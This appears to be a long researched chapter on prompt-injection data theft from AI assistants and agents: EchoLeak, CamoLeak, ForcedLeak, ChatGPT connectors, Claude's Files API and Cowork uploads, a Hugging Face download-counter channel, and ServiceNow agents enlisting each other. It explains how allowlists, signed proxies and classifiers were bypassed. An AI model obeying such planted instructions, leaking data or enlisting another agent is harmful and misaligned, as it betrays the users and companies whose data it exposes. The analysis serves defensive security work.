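Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installations a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, an automated GitHub workflow inserted the title of each pull request into a command without checking it. An attacker opened a pull request with commands in its title and used the resulting access to steal Nx's token for publishing packages. This was the older kind of injection, in which an ordinary program, rather than a language model, treats a stranger's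 text as instructions.

The attacker used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx on 26 August, and they stayed available for about four hours. According to OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the official advisory, an Nx extension for the editor VS Code fetched the latest version to check its number, so people could install a malicious version just by opening the editor.

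Once installed, a script searched the computer for credentials. It then used GitHub's command-line program and the victim's login to create a public repository under the victim's account and upload what it had found.

Language models had a minor part in the search. The script looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and prompted them to list potentially valuable files. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis of the leaked data by the cloud security company Wiz, found that this produced stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Some victims had no such tool, some tools were badly configured, and Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The roughly 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) similarly reports that only 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the list of files. The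 script's ordinary code collected the main credentials and did all the uploading, so the attack would have worked without any AI tool.

The attacker seems to have deliberately chosen GitHub repositories to receive the stolen data. They had used webhook.site, a public service that records incoming web requests, for the earlier theft of the Nx token. Wiz notes that the service limits anonymous users to 100 records, too few for an attack on this scale. The script uploaded data only if it found GitHub's command-line program and could create a repository. Wiz believes the attacker accepted this restriction to avoid setting up servers that investigators could trace.

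The uploads went to api.github.com. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) lists two kinds of request, one that creates a repository and one that saves a file in it. The second goes to the same type of address as the README edit in the Pac-Man example. A filter might have had a slightly better chance of detecting these uploads, because developers create repositories less often than they edit files. But it would have had to treat a normal action by the account's owner as suspicious, on a host that every developer at the company uses.

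Because the attacker published the data openly, GitHub could find the repositories, and it disabled them on the morning of 27 August. Wiz estimates that they had been exposed for about eight hours by then. Security companies could also read them. GitGuardian found 2,349 distinct secrets, about half of them still working, in 1,079 repositories, and Wiz counted more than 1,700 affected users.

Many of the repositories appeared in employees' personal accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and most said they had not known about the leaks.

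Disabling the repositories didn't cancel the leaked credentials. Each affected user had leaked at least a GitHub token, since the script needed one to create the repository. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of these tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took the repositories down. On 28 August an attacker began using them to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these repositories, from at least 480 accounts. GitGuardian counted 10,767, and neither company explains the difference. GitHub then revoked tokens in bulk, and by the evening of 30 August only about 5 per cent still worked.

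In this second wave, the attacker connected through the anonymity network Tor and changed the setting on each repository that controls who can read it, so the requests did not pass through the victims' networks. The requests also contained no private text, because the code was already on GitHub and the attacker did not need to upload it.

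## Data sent out through allowlisted domains and image proxies, May to October 2025

Alongside the newer leaks through pull requests and ticket replies, researchers published five attacks between May and October 2025 that used an older method, in which an assistant leaked private data through requests for the images in its answers. One of the five products, GitLab Duo, did not effectively stop the browser from contacting an attacker's server. The other four, Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT, Salesforce's Agentforce and GitHub Copilot Chat, restricted where images could come from, but in each case the data left through a host that the restriction allowed.

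### GitLab Duo, where the browser could contact any host

GitLab hosts software projects, as GitHub does, and its assistant Duo runs on Anthropic's Claude. Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published on 22 May 2025, describes how a stranger could hide instructions in a public project's source code, commit messages, issues, comments or descriptions of merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests). Duo has the same permissions as the person asking it a question, so when a developer asked about the public project, Duo could also fetch that developer's private code. It encoded the code in base64 and put it in an image's address.

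Duo's page displayed each answer line by line and could treat part of the text as HTML before the rest arrived. A sanitiser removed dangerous elements such as scripts but let image tags through by default. The browser then requested the image from the researchers' server.

Legit had reported the problem on 12 February. GitLab's patch stopped Duo from displaying images or forms that point outside gitlab.com, which was in effect an allowlist with one domain. How well such a list works depends on what strangers can do on the hosts it allows, which the other four attacks explored.

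### EchoLeak and a Microsoft service that fetched outside pages

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint sites. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, showed that an outsider with no access to Copilot could get internal data out just by emailing an employee. It called the attack EchoLeak.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that starts with an email containing instructions. When the employee who received it later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model then follows the instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write an image address containing it. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with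 sections on common office topics such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each one.

Several of Microsoft's defences failed. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions but missed the email, which read like a message to its human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but only those written in the most common Markdown syntax. It also normally cites its sources, but the injected instructions made it leave out the email.

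The page's CSP was harder to get past. The image rules, which Ravia reproduces, list 29 different hosts and wildcard patterns, nearly all belonging to Microsoft. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to load the image. The team could make the browser request any address on the listed hosts, but needed one of those hosts to pass the data on. A redirect like the one Tenable used against ChatGPT's check would not have got past the CSP.

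The team first found a SharePoint feature that fetched an outside page so that a site could embed it. An attacker could set up a SharePoint site and use the feature there, but the victim had to accept an invitation to the site first. Teams had a similar service that fetched any URL it received and needed no invitation. So the model wrote an image URL that pointed to a Teams host and contained the attacker's URL with the stolen data attached.

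The employee's browser sent a request to Teams, and Microsoft's servers then sent one to the attacker. The browser's CSP allowed the first request because it went to a listed host. The company's firewall would have handled that request as encrypted traffic to a Microsoft service that employees probably use all day. A proxy that decrypted the traffic could have found the attacker's address inside the Teams address, but a service that fetches outside content also receives outside addresses in normal use. Neither the CSP nor the firewall applied to the second request, because it started in Microsoft's network.

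Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged one to reach protected files. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and the Teams service was a second confused deputy. It fetched the attacker's page for Copilot because it was built to fetch pages, and the CSP allowed requests to the service because Microsoft owned it.

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, dates the full fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said the attack had affected no customers.

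The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has two severity scores on CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored it 9.3 (critical) and the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Since scores for the same flaw can differ by almost two points, the scores of 9.4 for ForcedLeak and 9.6 for CamoLeak do not show that those attacks were worse.

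Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that EchoLeak was the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Ravia argues that it was new because earlier attacks needed the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could steal only limited data. That is debatable, since Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bard also needed no click and could start from a document the victim had never asked for. EchoLeak was more serious mainly because Copilot could reach so much of a company's data.

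Microsoft seems to have focused its repair on what reaches the model and what the model can write. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot began removing embedded images and the less common form of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside email out of some answers. Neither they nor Ravia says whether Microsoft changed the Teams service. If it did not, any other Microsoft page that accepts Teams as an image source could have the same weakness.

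### ChatGPT's connectors and rented storage

In Zenity's attack on ChatGPT, the trusted host did not need to pass anything on, because the attacker was one of its customers.

OpenAI had recently added connectors, integrations that let ChatGPT search services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions hidden in tiny white text. When a user uploads it and asks for a summary, ChatGPT instead searches the user's Google Drive for API keys and writes an image address that contains them.

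The researchers first tried this with an ordinary outside server, but OpenAI's url_safe check rejected the address and no image appeared. They then tried Azure Blob Storage, the rented storage on windows.net that Rehberger had reported in 2024, which the check still accepted. They stored a small picture there, had ChatGPT display it, and read the victim's API keys in their request log.

Rehberger had to write a small program on Google's servers to collect the data from Bard, but Zenity needed only an image on Azure and a logging feature that Microsoft sells to any customer. The traffic through a company firewall would have been a connection to Microsoft's cloud, which many ordinary websites and applications also use.

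The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, is dated 6 August 2025, about ten months after Rehberger's report. With connectors, the same route could leak files from a user's Drive as well as chat history and stored memories. OpenAI should have closed this known route before giving ChatGPT access to much more private data.

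The attack requires the user to upload the attacker's file. Zenity argues that people upload documents from others every day, and that a malicious employee could plant instructions in files across a company. Zenity reports a working demonstration but no success rate, severity score or date for a fix. The stricter check that OpenAI introduced around this time should block the version Zenity showed, because OpenAI's web crawler could not have recorded an address ending in a victim's API keys.

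### ForcedLeak and a domain that Salesforce no longer owned

Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents that work with customer records. Noma Security reported a leak in Agentforce on 28 July 2025 and disclosed it on 25 September as ForcedLeak, with a severity score of 9.4.

*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report on a security forum, describes an attack that starts with a web form. Salesforce customers can put a form on their website for prospective buyers, and each submission becomes a *lead*, a record of a possible sale. Most of the form's fields hold 40 or 80 characters, but the description field holds 42,000, enough for an attacker to include instructions for an AI agent. The attacker submits the form and waits for an employee to ask Agentforce to look at the lead and draft a reply. The agent reads the description and follows the instructions. It collects the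 email addresses of the company's other leads and puts them in the URL of an image that it adds to its answer.

Agentforce's Content Security Policy allowed images from 22 domains and patterns. One of them covered my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5 and pointed it at its own server. The browser then sent the data there because the policy allowed that domain.

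A CSP matches hostnames and doesn't record who owns them. Salesforce presumably controlled the domain when it wrote the rule, and the rule stayed the same when the registration expired. A network administrator reading a log would probably not have noticed anything wrong, because the name looks like one of Salesforce's.

Salesforce got the domain back, which closed the route that Noma had used. The list that Noma published also included every subdomain of amazonaws.com, where Amazon rents out storage, and of cloudinary.com, an image hosting service. Both domains were probably still properly registered. An attacker might have been able to rent space on one of them and read the request log, as Zenity did on Azure, without buying a domain. Noma's report doesn't describe testing this, but if it would have worked, the list had other weaknesses besides the expired domain.

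Salesforce also made a broader change that would have covered those hosts. From 8 September 2025, it enforced an allowlist called Trusted URLs on the output of Agentforce and its Einstein AI services. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that an administrator must add any outside address to the Trusted URLs list or the agent's instructions before the agent can produce or call it. Standard Salesforce addresses are exempt. The rule applies to links as well as images, so it would also block an attack like the one on Slack AI.

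This is better than a single list shared by all customers, since a company that needs no outside images can allow none. It also makes each administrator responsible for maintaining a list, a job Salesforce had got wrong. An agent's links to outside documentation or feedback forms stop working until someone adds the host, so administrators are under some pressure to add hosts quickly. They can use wildcards that cover every subdomain, and an entry they add for one agent applies across the company's whole Salesforce account.

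Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses docs.google.com as its example and suggests adding it so that an agent can bring in documents from Google Drive. Superhuman's email assistant leaked data through the same host, so an administrator who follows the example may approve a domain where anyone can collect leaked data.

Administrators can reduce this risk through Salesforce's settings. PromptArmor advises them to avoid wildcards that cover sites with user-generated content, and to forbid images from a trusted host unless the agent needs to show them. If images from docs.google.com are forbidden, the domain could still appear in a link, but the attacker would need someone to click it.

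### CamoLeak and what a signature guarantees

GitHub had probably the most careful defence of the four, and it failed in the most interesting way.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* concerns Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website. Legit's researcher wrote instructions in a pull request's description using a hidden comment, an ordinary GitHub feature whose text does not appear on the page. When another user opened the pull request and asked Copilot to explain it, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions, which included access to private repositories.

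In the first version of the attack, Copilot put private code into a link that the victim had to click. An image would have removed the need for a click, but GitHub's CSP blocked images from hosts that GitHub did not own. GitHub instead loads outside images in READMEs and comments through a proxy called Camo.

When someone saves text containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a new one on Camo, which runs on a GitHub domain. The new address includes a *signature*, a code that GitHub computes from the original address and a secret key. When a browser requests the image, Camo checks the signature and, if it is valid, fetches the image from the outside server and passes it to the browser. If someone has altered the original address, the signature no longer matches and Camo refuses the request.

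This kind of signature guarantees that GitHub issued the address. The model does not have the key, so it cannot write a new, valid Camo address with a stolen password in it. Copilot's Teams problem could not have arisen here in the same form, because it relied on the Teams service fetching any address the model made up.

But anyone can have GitHub sign an outside address by submitting text through its public interface, which returns the text with signed addresses in place of the originals. The researcher set up a server and had GitHub sign a separate address on it for each letter and symbol. He put these addresses in the hidden instructions. Copilot then wrote the private text as a row of images, one per character, and the victim's browser requested them in order. Camo fetched each image from the researcher's server, whose log then contained the text. Every image was a single transparent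 pixel, so the victim saw nothing. He also made sure that a repeated letter caused a new request, since the browser might otherwise have reused its stored copy.

The attack encoded private data in the choice and order of addresses, not in the addresses themselves. GitHub had issued each address with a valid signature, but the signatures did not cover which addresses were used or in what order.

The amount of data that the order of requests can carry depends on how many signed addresses the attacker has. With 64 addresses, each request picks one of 64 and conveys log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so an access key of 40 characters drawn from a 64-character alphabet takes 40 requests. If GitHub had limited the attacker to two addresses, each request would convey one bit and the same key would take 240 requests. Having fewer addresses slows the leak, but two are enough if the attacker can tell which image the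 browser requested.

Rehberger had tried the same idea on ChatGPT in 2023 with only a few usable addresses, but Legit could get one from GitHub's system for every character it needed. Legit used the method to steal the description of an unpatched security flaw from an issue in a private project. It also had Copilot search a victim's code for Amazon cloud keys and leak what it found.

The victim's browser contacted only camo.githubusercontent.com, using the same kind of request it makes for any README with images hosted elsewhere. A data-loss scanner would have found no secret text in the requests, even if it could decrypt them. GitHub was better placed to notice the leak, because Camo was fetching a long run of one-pixel images from a single outside server. A rule against that pattern might have caught Legit's demonstration, though an attacker could use ordinary pictures and several servers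 instead.

GitHub's design had looked reasonable. Reddy and Gujral's September 2025 case study, for example, includes a chart of which defences should stop an attack like EchoLeak, and it marks a signed image proxy as effective against leaks that need no click. They describe the chart as theoretical and ran no experiments. The chart is right about EchoLeak, where the stolen data was part of the address, but CamoLeak shows that a signed proxy does not stop leaks when the model can choose among addresses signed in advance.

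Legit found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it to GitHub. GitHub said it had fixed the flaw as of 14 August. The fix stopped Copilot Chat from displaying any images. Legit published its findings in October, with a severity score of 9.6 for the flaw.

### Which of these a better list could have prevented

Of the four restrictions, only Salesforce's contained a clear mistake. The table compares what changing the list of permitted hosts could have achieved in each case.

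| Attack | Host the browser contacted | How the outsider got the data | Change to the list that would have blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams host | Teams fetched the attacker's address | Remove the Teams host that fetches outside pages |
| Zenity's connector attack | Azure storage | The attacker rented space and read the log | Allow only named storage accounts |
| ForcedLeak | An expired Salesforce domain | Noma had bought the domain | Delete the entry |
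| CamoLeak | GitHub's image proxy | The proxy requested images in an order that spelled the data | Remove the proxy, and all outside images with it |

Anyone who maintains an allowlist can prevent an attack like ForcedLeak by removing the domains that nobody uses and renewing the rest. The work is tedious and never finished, but users lose nothing, because an expired domain was not serving them any images.

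The Teams host was in normal use, and Microsoft still owned it and had allowlisted it on purpose. The entry allowed every subdomain of teams.microsoft.com. A narrower entry might have left out the subdomain that fetched outside pages, if Copilot did not need it, but someone at Microsoft would first have had to know what that service could do. Ravia describes a tedious search through Microsoft's many services to find it, and Microsoft would have to repeat that search whenever a team adds a feature. SharePoint would be easier to restrict, since a customer's name is part of its SharePoint address. Microsoft could in principle give each company a policy that allows only that company's sites.

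Azure storage addresses also begin with the customer's account name, so a list can allow particular accounts and exclude all others. Microsoft did this in Copilot's CSP, which names a few storage accounts. This suits a product that shows its own icons and logos. But ChatGPT shows pictures from all over the web, so OpenAI could hardly list the acceptable accounts and had to check whole addresses instead.

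An allowlist entry could not have separated good uses of Camo from bad ones, because the attacker's images and a project's legitimate images come from the same host and carry signatures from the same key. GitHub could either keep showing outside images in the chat and accept the leak, or stop showing them.

Removing images is a blunt fix, but it works against all five attacks in this group. If the browser never requests an image, the attacks fail regardless of who owns a host, what it relays or in what order the model lists its addresses. GitHub gave up fairly little, because people mostly ask Copilot Chat about code. The decision would be harder for a sales assistant that shows product pictures.

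The fix leaves links in place, including the kind Legit used first, which the victim had to click. It also has no effect on requests the agent makes itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can be connected to Gmail. A planted email made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an attacker's web address with that data included in it. OpenAI's servers made the visit, so the user's browser had no image to block, and a company monitoring its own computers could miss the leak. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

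## The attacker's own account on an allowlisted service, October 2025 to August 2026

An agent that can run code can send data out without an image or a browser. By October 2025, Anthropic had begun letting its chatbot Claude make network requests from a sandbox, an isolated environment where Claude runs the programs it writes. The sandbox could contact only a short list of hosts. The first was Anthropic's own API, the interface that lets customers, who may include attackers, use Claude from their own programs.

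### An upload with someone else's key

Rehberger noticed that entry while checking Anthropic's default network setting, "Package managers only". Package managers download ready-made software, and the list looked limited to what they need. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he writes that he first considered having Claude send messages to an attacker's Anthropic account. He then found the Files API, which stores whole files for the account's owner to retrieve.

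Anthropic uses the key in each API request to determine which account the request belongs to. An injected agent can therefore upload a file to the attacker's account by using the attacker's key.

In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains planted instructions and a key. Claude looks up the user's most recent chat, using Anthropic's recently added feature for searching past conversations. It saves the text as a file in the sandbox and runs a short program that uploads the file to the attacker's account. Rehberger gives the limit as 30 MB per upload, and an agent can make several.

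The attack worked the first time he tried it, but Claude then refused for a long while, objecting particularly to a key written out in the document. He eventually got the attack working again but did not publish the exact text he used. Claude's training made the attack harder, though he gives no success rate.

In its web app, claude.ai, Claude runs code entirely on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The upload therefore never crossed the user's network, so an employer's firewall could not inspect it. Anthropic's own filter handled the request but checked only the host.

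Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Within an hour he got a reply closing the report as out of scope, on the grounds that the problem was a model safety issue. He disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." He had the better argument, because the leak depended on a default network rule that Anthropic had chosen, regardless of how the model behaved.

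On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that leaks of this kind were in scope and said it should not have closed the report, which it blamed on a process error. The confirmation didn't change the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation already warned that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Rehberger suggested a firmer control that would let the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

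The route was still open in claude.ai months later. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how researchers at Oasis Security used it in an attack that began with a Google advertisement. The advertisement showed a claude.com address, which Google accepted because it checks the host name. A page on claude.com that could redirect visitors to any site sent them to a Claude chat with a prompt already filled in, part of it invisible. If the visitor pressed Enter, Claude searched their past conversations and uploaded what it found to the attacker's account. Anthropic had fixed the hidden prompt by the time Oasis published in March 2026, but the article, last updated on 27 May, still lists the redirect and the upload route as "currently being addressed".

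### The same upload from Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the user's own, and can read any folder the user connects to it. Two days after the release, PromptArmor showed that Cowork had inherited the problem. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) dates the demonstration to 14 January.

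PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files. The user also uploads a "skill" found online, a file that tells Claude how to do a particular kind of work, without noticing that it contains hidden instructions. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder, those instructions make it upload the largest file to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asks for approval. In the demonstration, the file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, and the attacker could then question Claude about it.

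PromptArmor ran this version on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. In a separate test, it got the more capable Opus 4.5 to upload customer records after a user supplied a malicious guide for connecting a new AI tool. PromptArmor reports no success rate for either model. Anthropic has since published results for a later model, Opus 4.7, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Single attacks succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, and about 5 to 6 per cent succeeded when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

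Anthropic had warned Cowork's users to look out for suspicious actions. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who aren't programmers, and PromptArmor agreed. An approval prompt before each upload might not have helped much. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, mostly developers, approved about 93 per cent of its permission requests.

### Anthropic's fix and the hosts it leaves out

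Anthropic explained the fix in its account of how it contains Claude, which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 May. A proxy now intercepts traffic from Cowork's virtual machine to Anthropic's API and accepts only requests that carry the session token Anthropic issued to that machine. If an injected agent uses the attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request.

The check has to happen on the user's side because, to Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program. The attacker's key is valid and permits file uploads. Only the virtual machine can check whether the key came from the user's session.

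Anthropic wrote that it had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations and now considers it a "capability grant", meaning that listing a domain gives the agent every function that anyone can reach there. Anthropic had meant to let Cowork call the model, but it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. The new description is more accurate, but it makes a list much harder to review because the reviewer has to know what each service can do.

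The fix covers only one host. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, an outside analysis of the software, found that Cowork's proxy decrypts only the traffic to api.anthropic.com. The proxy checks GitHub and the package sites PyPI and npm by host name and passes their encrypted traffic through unread. Pluto did not test whether an agent could leak data through these sites, but PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns that an injected agent could upload data to a public GitHub repository, or publish it as an npm package, which anyone with a free account can do. More generally, PromptArmor says that any service that accepts writes from account holders can be used to leak data if the attacker supplies the credentials.

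Filtering by host still stops simpler attacks. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs, since the request appeared to come from its own user. A host filter would have blocked the transfer as long as the outside address was not on the allowlist. If the prompt had sent the credentials to the attacker's account on an allowlisted service, the filter would have let them through.

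### Claude Code and the public download counter

Elad Meged, a researcher at Novee Security, found a case where the agent uploaded nothing. He presented it in August 2026 at Black Hat USA, a security conference, along with flaws in Google's and OpenAI's coding agents. He tested each agent in its maker's own repository with the default settings, so the vendors could not blame a customer's configuration.

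According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged found three flaws in the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. The first let him run any program. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the command line, he leaked secrets through read commands that Claude Code approved automatically. When Anthropic fixed that too, he leaked them through the download counters on Hugging Face.

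MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026) is the official entry for this last flaw, CVE-2026-54316. Claude Code retrieves web pages with a tool called WebFetch, and Anthropic had pre-approved huggingface.co for it as a bare host name. The approval therefore covered every path on the site, including an attacker's own repositories. For these pages, WebFetch also bypassed the setting that limits which tools an agent may use, so even users who had carefully restricted Claude Code were exposed.

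The flaw affected Claude Code from version 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163 fixed it. Wiz dates the patch to 17 June 2026. The official entry followed on 23 June. According to the advisory that GitLab reproduces, users with automatic updates had already received the fix by then. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation at that time.

The severity scores differ widely. The official entry has a score of 6.0 (medium) on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale. The software company Red Hat gave the flaw a draft score of 5.3 on version 3.1, partly because it judged the attack difficult. Wiz lists 9.1 (critical), also on version 3.1, without saying who assigned it. That score is hard to reconcile with the official description, because a flaw that only exposes data can't score above 8.6 under the version 3.1 formula. Whoever arrived at 9.1 must have counted some other harm, such as altered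 data. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, may add to the confusion by listing the CVE number beside remote code execution, which was an earlier flaw in Meged's series. The score of 10.0 in the same article belongs to Google's Gemini CLI.

### How a read can act as a write

The agent only fetched files, but each fetch raised a download count that the attacker could look up. The official entry classifies the flaw partly as a *covert storage channel*, a way of passing information by changing something another party can observe.

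This works under three conditions. The request must leave a trace on the service, the attacker must be able to see that trace, and the injected agent must be able to choose among requests that leave different traces. An attacker can easily meet the last condition on a site where they can create as many files as they like. The Azure storage case met all three through a request log that only the attacker could read.

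A tool's "read-only" label describes what the tool does for the user, not what the server records about the request or who can see that record. Anthropic probably pre-approved the site because retrieving a public page seemed harmless, as it is for most pages.

A counter can carry far less data than an upload. Suppose that one request to Hugging Face conveys one character, and compare it with Rehberger's 30 MB limit for the Files API:

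| | Upload to the Files API | Download counter |
|---|---|---|
| Data conveyed by one request | Up to 30 MB | About one character |
| Requests for a 100-character key | 1 | 100 |
| Requests for a 1 MB text file | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Requests for a 30 MB text file | 1 | 30,000,000 |

At one request per second, leaking the key takes less than two minutes, the 1 MB file more than eleven days and the 30 MB file almost a year. These times assume one character per request, since neither Witts nor the official entry gives a measured rate, and the actual rate may be lower. A server log records the order of requests, as in CamoLeak, but a counter shows only a total. The attacker would also need a way to work out each character's position from the totals, which could take more requests.

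A slow channel is still dangerous if the secret is short. Underhill reports that the credentials at risk in Meged's research included GitHub tokens and Anthropic API keys. An attacker with a GitHub token can download private code directly, so the code never has to pass through the counter.

This also limits what a cap on requests could achieve. If Claude Code allowed only 20 fetches per session, leaking a 1 MB file would take an impractical 50,000 sessions, but leaking the 100-character key would take only five. On a public project, the attacker could plant a new instruction for each session.

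### Where a request identifies the tenant

In both the Files API leak and the Hugging Face leak, the rule allowed a host that many customers share, but the danger came from one customer's space on it. A rule can tell customers apart only if it checks the part of the request that identifies them, and that part varies by service.

Amazon's storage service, like Azure's, can include the name of the customer's storage area in the host name. Even a filter that can't decrypt traffic could therefore distinguish between customers if the administrator allowlists exact host names.

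Hugging Face, like GitHub, puts the repository's owner in the path. WebFetch already had the full address when it decided whether to ask the user, so Claude Code could read the owner without a decrypting proxy. Anthropic could have pre-approved particular paths from the start. Red Hat likewise describes the fault as a missing path restriction.

A path rule wouldn't have stopped the Files API leak, because every customer uploads to the same address on api.anthropic.com and only the key differs. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the key, but the key doesn't identify the account's owner. The proxy needs either a list of permitted keys, which is roughly what Anthropic built for Cowork, or help from the service.

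### Tenant restrictions

Several cloud services already offer that help through *tenant restrictions*, which limit the accounts that people can use from a company's network. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* explains its version. The customer's proxy decrypts each request to Claude and adds a header listing the organisations that the customer permits. Anthropic refuses any request from an account outside those organisations, whether it uses an API key or an ordinary login. Anthropic tells administrators to have the proxy overwrite any such header already on the request, because an agent following injected instructions could otherwise add one naming the attacker's organisation.

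Trend Micro's *Adding a tenancy restriction* lists similar headers for Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Dropbox. OpenAI's *Corporate network controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one for ChatGPT. Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists GitHub as a supported service in *Configure Custom Headers* (2026). On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a company can instead attach a policy to its private network connection so that its programs there reach only its own organisation's storage.

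Companies mostly use these headers to keep employees from logging in to personal accounts at work, as Trend Micro's *Adding tenancy restriction* explains. An agent that uses an attacker's key is similarly using an outside account from inside the network.

Anthropic's version should therefore have stopped the Cowork leak in an office that used it. Cowork's virtual machine runs on the employee's computer, so the upload would have passed through the company's proxy, and Anthropic would have refused the attacker's key. The company would have needed a proxy that decrypts the traffic and either an Enterprise plan or an organisation account for the API. The restriction would not have protected an employee working from home without that proxy. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers the government edition of Claude, states that the restriction applies only to traffic passing through the customer's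 proxy.

The same header would not have stopped Rehberger's version in claude.ai. The company's proxy could add it to the employee's chat session, but the sandbox made the upload over a separate connection that began on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic would have had to apply the restriction there itself, as Rehberger had suggested.

Tenant restrictions would not have helped with Hugging Face either, because anyone can download a public file without logging in, which leaves the service no account to check against the list. They would not have stopped the Azure storage leak for the same reason. Microsoft's header controls which accounts people can sign in to, but the victim's browser was loading a public picture, which needed no sign-in.

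An account allowlist does not stop an agent that posts from the victim's own account, because that account is on the list. The maintainer of the Pac-Man project used their own GitHub token, so any rule that let them work would also have allowed the pull request containing their salary. In the Nx compromise, many of the stolen credentials went to employees' personal accounts. Restricting GitHub accounts might have blocked some of those uploads, but it would not have blocked the creation of a public repository under an approved account. In the Jira demonstration, the agent wrote to a ticket in the company's own tenant, so there was no outside account to block.

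## Business records, email and internal messages as the outlet, November 2025 to May 2026

Private data can reach the wrong person without leaving a company's software. In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security for business applications, described how a user with few permissions could get an AI agent to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into one of the user's own tickets. The attack used Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow, a platform where companies keep IT requests and other work records. Both tickets were in the same company's account, so limiting the agent to that account would not have prevented the leak.

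### One ServiceNow agent enlists another

Now Assist agents can pass work to each other. If an agent can't finish a job, a component called the Orchestrator looks for another agent that can. It searches only agents on the same team whose settings make them discoverable. By default, ServiceNow makes agents discoverable when a customer publishes them, and puts agents published to the same chat channel on one team.

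AppOmni's Aaron Costello set up two ready-made ServiceNow agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. The ticket agent reads and summarises incident tickets, and the record agent can read, create and update records across many tables. He also created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

As that user, he filed a ticket with instructions for any agent that read it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so alone. When the administrator had the ticket agent process the new ticket, the agent enlisted the record agent, which made the copy. The user then opened their own ticket and read the confidential text.

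ServiceNow's access rules had kept this user out of the confidential ticket. But Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. Once the text was in the user's ticket, that ticket's rules let its owner read it. Access rules like these protect a record but don't cover text copied from it to somewhere else.

ServiceNow's servers copied the data, so a company firewall would have handled only the administrator's connection to ServiceNow and, later, the user's. Both people were allowed to use the service.

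ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the tests. The company told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. He told The Hacker News (2025) that he found the behavior alarming because it wasn't a bug.

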